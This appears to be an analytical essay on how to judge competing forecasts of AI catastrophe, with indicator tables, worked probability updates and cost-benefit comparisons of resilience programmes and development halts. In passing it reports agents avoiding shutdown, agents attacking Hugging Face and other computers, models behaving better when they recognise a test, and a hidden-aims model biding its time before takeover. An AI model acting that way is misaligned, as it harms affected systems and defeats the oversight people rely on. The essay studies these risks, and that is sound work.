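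### Ten indicators for the end of 2028

Neither camp has published expected values for most of the measures below, so the second and third columns give values inferred from each camp's arguments. The cut-offs are rough.

| Indicator | If the catastrophe forecast is right | If the limited-impact forecast is right | Latest value and publisher | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress at a leading developer, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | At least 4 times | Less than 2 times | 1.9 times at Anthropic (METR) | Catastrophe, moderately |
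| Research papers by AI, given only a question, that expert reviewers accept | Most | Few | None of two, with a model since overtaken (the CRUX team) | Limited impact, weakly |
| Share of AI development done by AI | AI chooses most research directions | AI writes the code, people choose the directions | Over 90% of Anthropic's code, but people direct the main research (Anthropic and METR) | Neither yet |
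| Speed-up of safety research, compared with capabilities research | Much smaller | About equal | No figure from outside evaluators | Unknown |
| An AI agent that can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | Evaluators find one | Evaluators find none | Internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment (METR) | Catastrophe, moderately |
| Worst incident caused by misaligned AI | Over $1 billion in damage, or weeks before anyone notices | Far less damage, and a quick end | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, with little lasting damage (METR and Redwood Research staff) | Catastrophe, moderately |
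| Detecting and correcting misalignment | Fixes fail in stronger models | Auditors find hidden aims, and fixes last | Severe actions in a replay of one incident fell from 80% to 30% in newer models (Anthropic) | Limited impact, weakly |
| Binding rules on internal deployment | No outside inspection of unreleased models | The United States or the EU requires it | Two US states require summaries that companies write themselves (state laws) | Catastrophe, weakly |
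| US economic growth | Possibly above 5% a year, possibly normal | 1.5–3% a year | No large effect from AI so far (official statistics, reviewed by Todd) | Limited impact, weakly |
| Growth of compute in the largest training runs | At least fourfold a year | Twofold a year or less | About fourfold a year (Epoch AI) | Catastrophe, weakly |

The pace of progress is probably the most useful of these to watch over the next two years. If AI's help with research compounds, the multiple should keep rising, whereas a single gain from new training methods would leave it flat or falling. Someone would have to repeat METR's measurement with the same method, preferably at several companies. A rising multiple wouldn't contradict every sceptic, because some already expect AI's abilities to improve quickly.

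Kapoor and colleagues, who are sceptics, plan to repeat their open-ended research evaluations regularly with better models. Because sceptics designed this test, they would find it hard to explain away a run of accepted papers.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of AI development it does. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code but that the gain in productivity is unclear. That share can't rise much further, and people could still be making every important decision when it reaches 100%. The number of major experiments chosen by AI rather than by people would be harder to collect but much more informative.

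The fall from 80% to 30% in severe actions is encouraging, but Anthropic was replaying an incident it already knew about. Researchers could run a stricter test by training an unintended aim into a model, asking auditors who don't know the aim to find it, and checking whether the same fix works on the next generation of models.

Rules on internal deployment could change soon. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of development. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, who cites Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would count as a binding rule, unlike the voluntary wait. Anthropic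 released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If that is a typical gap, the voluntary wait takes up less than a fifth of it, and the legal one would take up most or all.

Sceptics cite economic growth more confidently than any other number, and ordinary growth through 2028 would support their view of the economy. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a takeover could begin inside an AI developer before AI had much effect elsewhere. Several of the other rows overlap. For example, more compute speeds up research, which in turn speeds up progress, so the ten rows are not independent evidence.

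### Observations that tell us little

A record score on an AI test should barely change anyone's view of the risk, unless the test covers a task that one camp had said AI could not do, such as original research.

A chatbot's silly mistake is just as uninformative. People who expect catastrophe and people who don't both know that AI's abilities are uneven, and an agent could break into a company's computers without being able to count the letters in a word. Errors are useful evidence when they happen on tasks that the route to catastrophe requires, and when they persist through several generations of models.

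Share prices are weak evidence of what AI can do because they also depend on interest rates, lawsuits and competition. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his plan to slow AI development, though they had dipped below their issue price the week before. Investors may have liked the lower legal risk, or hoped that rivals would have to slow down more. Prices are even less useful for judging the risk of extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

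The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against forecasts of one, but it builds up very slowly. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.5% a year and a sceptic puts it at almost nothing, it would take about 138 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds that the forecaster is right rather than the sceptic. For a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% a year, it would take between six and seven years.

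### How measurements go wrong

Some of the best evidence never reaches the public. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show how much is missing but don't let readers check the conclusions.

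The wording of a public summary can also mislead. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in its public August report, described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

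Two versions of the same measure can produce different results. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. Even if the jump was real, it could have come from the model's unusually large size, in which case progress would slow again once the increase in size was over.

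Tests also become too easy. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that it included both almost no progress since January and a time horizon far beyond her December forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists evaluation methods among the systems that are struggling to keep up with AI.

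Surveys of staff are cheap and can track changes over time. Redwood Research argues that how much AI speeds up researchers is among the most relevant things to measure, because it shows how close AI is to automating research. But in May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to support its safety case. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and it is hard to get accurate answers about productivity.

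A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks the rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will find a rate of about 1.9%, less than a fifth of the rate in real use. Mistaking real use for a test is dangerous too. In Anthropic's incidents of 2026, Claude models attacked real computers while reasoning that they were in a simulation. Developers can reduce both problems by checking samples of a model's real work, but they then have to wait for rare failures to happen.

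Vague thresholds are easy to move after the fact. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when it is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its share offering document, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already crossed it, but METR's estimate of the pace is too uncertain to settle whether it has.

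Sceptics also change their thresholds. Some who once said that language models couldn't reason now say that AI can't choose good research questions. The newer claim may be correct, but it is testable only if they say what would count as success. Both camps would do better to write down the measure, the baseline, the date and the name of an independent judge before the results come in.

### Plans for measuring AI development in public

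Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed an early-warning system for AI research in a talk at Anthropic. He urged developers to track the pace of software progress, test whether AI could carry out hard research tasks alone, and measure how much it helped their staff. He wanted protective measures, including outside oversight and better security, in place by the time the warning signs appeared.

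In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They want to measure how automation affects oversight as well as how much research AI does, because automation could make AI development easier or harder to supervise. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by leaving detailed logs and helping to check them.

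Chan and colleagues' measures include how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it subverts the research process. Some are most useful in combination. If AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be worse than either change alone. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare the speed-up of safety research with that of capabilities research, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the table.

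One proposal is for governments to build confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish aggregate figures for the whole industry. That would ease companies' worries about trade secrets, but an average can hide the most dangerous developer. If four companies were progressing at 1.2 times their old pace and a fifth at four times its old pace, the average would be 1.76.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed public measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It also released a snapshot of its own figures for these measures. It said it would place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Amodei says some of these evaluators have since started work.

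Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the three choices. The first is meant to show when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading the work, for instance by choosing research directions. The second matters because agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. Outsiders can count chips and electricity, though they need access to a company's records to see how much compute goes to experiments and how much to customers.

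These measures are closely related to what the two forecasts disagree about, and they would change before most kinds of harm occurred. Their weakness is that the company being measured designed them. They would be much more useful if several companies reported them every quarter under the same definitions and the outside evaluators could publish even embarrassing results.

OpenAI's proposed capability limits would rely on a different kind of measure, pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. Kaplan values it as a research tool because developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. But loss is falling at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both forecasts predict it will keep falling.

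### A catastrophe without warning signs

A model that hides its aims while operating inside an AI developer could take over with no visible warning. Carlsmith described how such a model might behave well until it had a good chance of success. As models became capable enough to do this, reported incidents would fall and test results would improve, but the same would happen if developers had learned how to align their models. A year with few reported incidents would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

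Other routes to catastrophe would produce more observable evidence. The first attack with an AI-designed virus could come as a surprise, but researchers can measure beforehand how much AI helps people with laboratory work. A gradual loss of human influence would show up over decades in employment, government and public spending, though people might disagree about what the changes meant.

To detect hidden aims, developers would need methods that don't rely on the model's behaviour alone, such as examining its internal workings. Auditors can practise on models with deliberately planted aims, and their success rate would indicate how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. Even if a model's aims stayed completely hidden, people could still measure the pace of research, the compute behind it and the decisions handed over to AI. A government that feared this route would therefore have to base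 its triggers for action on those measurements and act before it had proof of misalignment.

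## Combining the evidence into a probability

Governments that think a catastrophe is likely will set lower thresholds for action, so someone has to turn the mixed evidence into a probability. The arithmetic is easy. The worst mistakes come from treating related things as independent, which can change the answer severalfold. The example below uses only invented inputs and goes from a starting probability to a choice of policy.

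### A worked update

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that by the end of 2045 AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity or people will permanently lose control of it. The reader then considers three pieces of evidence. The likelihood ratio for each is the probability of seeing that evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't.

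| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| METR finds that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up from AI | 1.5 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| Most businesses still make little use of AI | 0.7 | 2.1 to 19 | 10% |

The ratios are modest because even people who hold the catastrophe forecast mostly expect to survive. So evidence that is three times as likely under their forecast as under the other will usually be less than three times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't.

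The second and third rows of evidence overlap. METR's finding and the staff reports both concern faster research at one company, over much the same months. Once the reader knows that progress has doubled, they would expect the staff to feel faster whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If the reports add nothing, the factor of 1.5 drops out, leaving odds of 1.4 to 19 and a probability of about 7% instead of 10%.

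Pieces of evidence often overlap only in part. How much a second observation adds depends on how much more likely it is, *given the first*, in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. If it is 1.2 times as likely, the probability of catastrophe is about 8%.

### Limiting factors that fail together

The same mistake distorts the estimate more when a sceptic combines reasons for optimism. A sceptic might assume that technical limits, slow adoption, regulation and public resistance would each be enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is generous, since slow adoption does little against misuse. If each has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

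But very fast AI progress would strain all four at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such progress, in which case each factor has only a 30% chance of holding, and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case each has an 80% chance. Each factor still holds 70% of the time overall, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. The chance that all four fail is now:

0.2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 4.9%

That is six times the figure that assumes independence, and nearly all of it comes from the fast case. A sceptic who estimated every factor correctly but treated them as independent would still get the total badly wrong.

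Professional forecasters also make the mistake of treating stages as independent. The pseudonymous blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is probably strong enough for the later ones, so the true chance was much higher.

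A fifth safeguard of the same kind would cut the independent estimate by 70% but the correlated one by only about 30%, to 3.4%. A safeguard that kept its 70% chance of holding even when progress was fast would cut the correlated estimate to 1.5%. Finding one such safeguard is worth more than adding several that depend on having plenty of time.

### Varying the inputs

Nobody knows the right likelihood ratios, so it helps to change each input in turn and see how the result changes. Dropping the staff reports, for example, gives a central result of 6.9%.

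| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 2% to 12% | 2.8% to 16% |
| Ratio for faster research at Anthropic | 2 | 1 to 4 | 3.6% to 12.8% |
| Ratio for shallow business use | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 9.5% |

Setting all three inputs to their lowest values gives 1%, and setting them all to their highest gives 35%, but all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the right value and the errors are unrelated, the result has roughly a 90% chance of lying between 2% and 20%. An accurate summary is "about 7%, and probably between 2% and 20%".

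The starting probability affects the result most. It depends on whether AI is more like electricity or a rival species, and no experiment will settle that soon. The likelihood ratio for faster research has the second-largest effect, and new measurements could improve that estimate within a year. It makes sense to work hardest on this ratio because it is the most influential assumption that evidence could soon change.

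Some disagreements also disappear once people settle a deeper one, which Koçak and colleagues call a root divergence. For example, two people who argue about whether regulators will keep up may really disagree about how fast AI will improve, and discussing regulators won't resolve that.

A wide range can also make an average misleading. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he preferred to show the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3.5%, even though the reader is certain that the risk is not 3.5%. That average is still the right figure to use for a bet that must be placed today, but the distribution matters when there is time to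 find out which risk is real.

### Deferring to people who disagree

Many well-informed people would reject the figure of 6.9%. Some philosophers hold that if you thought someone was as likely as you to get a question right, you should give their answer as much weight as your own. Others reply that a person who has in fact reasoned better needn't give way. With AI, hardly any two people are equally reliable on every part of the question, so it is better to decide how much to defer on each part separately. For example, someone with a good record of forecasting the pace of progress deserves deference mainly about pace.

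Combining other people's forecasts also requires choosing how to average them. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The simple average of these is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds (the square root of their product) gives a probability of 1.7%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the online version of Bates's essay, thought the geometric mean of odds was a fair default but accepted there was a case for the simple average.

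The geometric mean works well for combining estimates from people who look at the same evidence and make unrelated errors. A simple average makes more sense if the reader thinks one group has the right picture but can't tell which group it is, and that seems closer to the situation with AI. Its weakness is that the highest estimate dominates, so the average would still be 10% if the sceptics had said one in a million.

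If the reader gives half the weight to the 6.9% and a quarter to each group, and pretends that everyone answered the same question, the arithmetic mean is 8.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.5%. Both lie well inside the range of 2% to 20%, so deferring to the groups has not made the estimate more precise. If the reader had taken the original 5% from the same forecasters, deferring to them would also count their views twice.

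### Whether one number means anything

A probability for an event that can't be repeated describes how confident someone is, given what they know. Some people object to all such probabilities, but the blogger Scott Alexander has defended them many times, most recently in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where his examples include a landing on Mars before 2050.

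But a probability of 7% can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. A doctor might give that figure after seeing a thousand similar patients, and a reader might reach it by making up three likelihood ratios. Specialists in risk therefore recommend giving a range and describing the knowledge behind it. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator might put a model's chance of producing inaccurate information at "between 25% and 50%" rather than at 40%.

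*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that to assign probabilities, a forecaster has to divide the future into events that can be described, but nobody may have thought of some of the dangers from advanced AI. A forecaster can reserve a share of the probability for "something else" but has no good way to decide how large that share should be. Written scenarios are useful because they can identify some of these dangers.

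A range of probabilities doesn't always settle a decision. An estimate of 2% to 20% is enough to justify a policy that is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1%, but it can't settle whether to adopt one that is worthwhile only above 10%. A risk modeller commenting on Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, since people need the probability only to make particular decisions.

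### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

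A good record doesn't justify relying on personal judgement, they argue, because ordinary scoring can't detect someone who exaggerates tiny risks. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the other is better using the Brier score, and still around a hundred million using a logarithmic score. Logarithmic scoring also sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give higher figures.

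They also argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch isn't such a reason. Officials may interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. People can also use numbers to show how they would react to news. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, expects a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack with a probability of 1%, and would raise that estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if the attack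 happened.

Those three figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake somewhat helps Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

Her best real example is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a crowd can weigh confusing news well. It gives much less reason to trust a crowd about extinction, because wars have many precedents and this forecast was settled within weeks.

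Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no track record can be used to distinguish a true risk of 1% from one in a million. This is a weaker reason to do without probabilities, because a government that decides not to act is also relying on a judgement that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil. He asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if it is high.

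Another reader of the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would *change* the risk. If astronomers were sure to deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to pay for deflection.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Ignorance pushes some estimates up. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years, so he says there is a 5% chance that it will. That is roughly 700 times the scientific estimate of about 0.007%.

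Extrapolating from data can push estimates down just as far. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended its trend line from the death toll of the worst attack on record to the death of every human, and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in fifty years. The data cover only far smaller death tolls, and a slight bend in the line would change the answer a thousandfold. He doesn't recommend taking the estimate seriously.

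| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting evidence twice | Several items come from the same company, data or group of friends |
| Treating safeguards as independent | Every extra safeguard cuts the risk by the same large fraction |
| False modesty | The forecaster gives about 5% to any unfamiliar danger |
| Stretching the data | The predicted event is thousands of times larger than any in the record |
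| Anchoring | The answer changes greatly when the question asks for "1 in X" |
| Copying | Estimates cluster around a famous person's figure, with no separate reasoning |
| One-way updating | Bad news raises the estimate, but good news never lowers it |
| Switching events | The evidence is about jobs or test scores, and the conclusion is about extinction |

People can easily miss that they are updating in only one direction. If a serious AI break-in would raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, a year without one has to lower it, at least slightly.

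### What different probabilities would justify

Small risks of enormous harm can justify a lot of spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. He assumes that extinction would come in about ten years, that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it.

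| Risk of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |

The result changes abruptly at low risks. By Jones's approximate formula, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to about 0.3%, because the first dollar then buys too little safety. He also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between zero and 2% along with the other inputs. In 65% of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was to spend nothing.

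All of this counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A government can accept this conclusion without giving great weight to unborn generations. Giving them that much weight could justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation.

The weak part of Jones's calculation is its assumption about how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If spending were five times less effective than he assumes, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. The model also assumes that AI development continues, so a high figure in the table is not an argument for stopping development.

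Stopping AI development has a different drawback, because AI might save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of killing all eight billion people. Jones found in earlier work that people might rationally accept fairly large risks from AI if it made them live longer. *The AI Dilemma* extends that work by adding the possibility that the economy grows without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

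### Policies that help under both forecasts

A policy is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Call the cost of a catastrophe 100 units. The risk at which a policy breaks even is then:

break-even risk = (cost − other benefits + new harm) / (share of risk removed × 100)

| Policy (all values invented) | Cost | Other effects | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
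| Resilience programme | 0.1 | Saves 0.08 on ordinary hacking and epidemics | 10% | 0.2% |
| Halting development for some years | 5 | None | 50% | 10% |
| The same halt, if it creates a new 2% risk | 5 | Adds 2 in expected harm | 50% | 14% |

The reader's whole range of 2% to 20% and a sceptic's 0.5% are both above the break-even point for resilience. The halt is worthwhile only in the upper part of the reader's range. Resilience is worthwhile even at low probabilities because it is cheap and would recover most of its cost even if AI never threatened anyone.

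Kapoor and Narayanan describe what such a programme could include in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Experts would use AI to look for weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids, and governments would pay people who reported flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and trusted specialists would look for gaps in the defences by trying to produce dangerous compounds with AI's help. RAND notes that firms, towns and individuals can also build resilience, as they did in earlier civil-defence programmes.

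They also point to the record in computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They admit that the change was rough, and that 15-year-olds took down large websites before the defences caught up.

Both camps should also want research that produces better evidence. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is 10%, so the halt in the second row exactly breaks even. If research could show which figure was right, a government could halt development only if the risk was 18%. It would gain 4 units half the time, so the research would be worth up to 2 units, or twenty times the price of the resilience programme, provided the answer came in time to act on it.

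The two camps already agree on some policies. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) support openness from developers, independent audits, and governments that can track AI's capabilities. They would also keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

Despite this agreement, little has been done to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government's weakness at ordinary policymaking, since resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. Resilience also does little against an AI that people can no longer stop.

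### The dangers of drastic measures

Halting development could make the world more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Enriched uranium is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think competitors can match the best models within months. To keep powerful AI out of people's hands, a government would have to license models, ban open weights and perhaps restrict where researchers could travel.

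Those powers might outlast the emergency. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. If a small group could cause a catastrophe by using AI to seize power, state control of every advanced model would make that seizure easier.

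A ban can also fail suddenly. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on the ban and neglected its hospitals' software would be worse off than one that had never tried a ban.

These are good arguments against a permanent ban run by one government, but they are less convincing against a short halt that several governments can verify. The pair were writing in May 2026, before the summer's break-ins, and mainly about misuse. They don't object much to giving defenders time to prepare, and a few months may matter a lot if AI research is speeding up. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, accepts that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive and thinks the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

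A government can prepare for a halt without ordering one. It can register large clusters of chips, train inspectors and agree with other countries on how to check that AI training has stopped. That would cost far less than a halt, and the inspectors would produce useful evidence even if no halt were needed. The preparations pose the same danger on a smaller scale, because a later government could misuse the register, so legislators would need to limit in advance who could order a halt and for how long.
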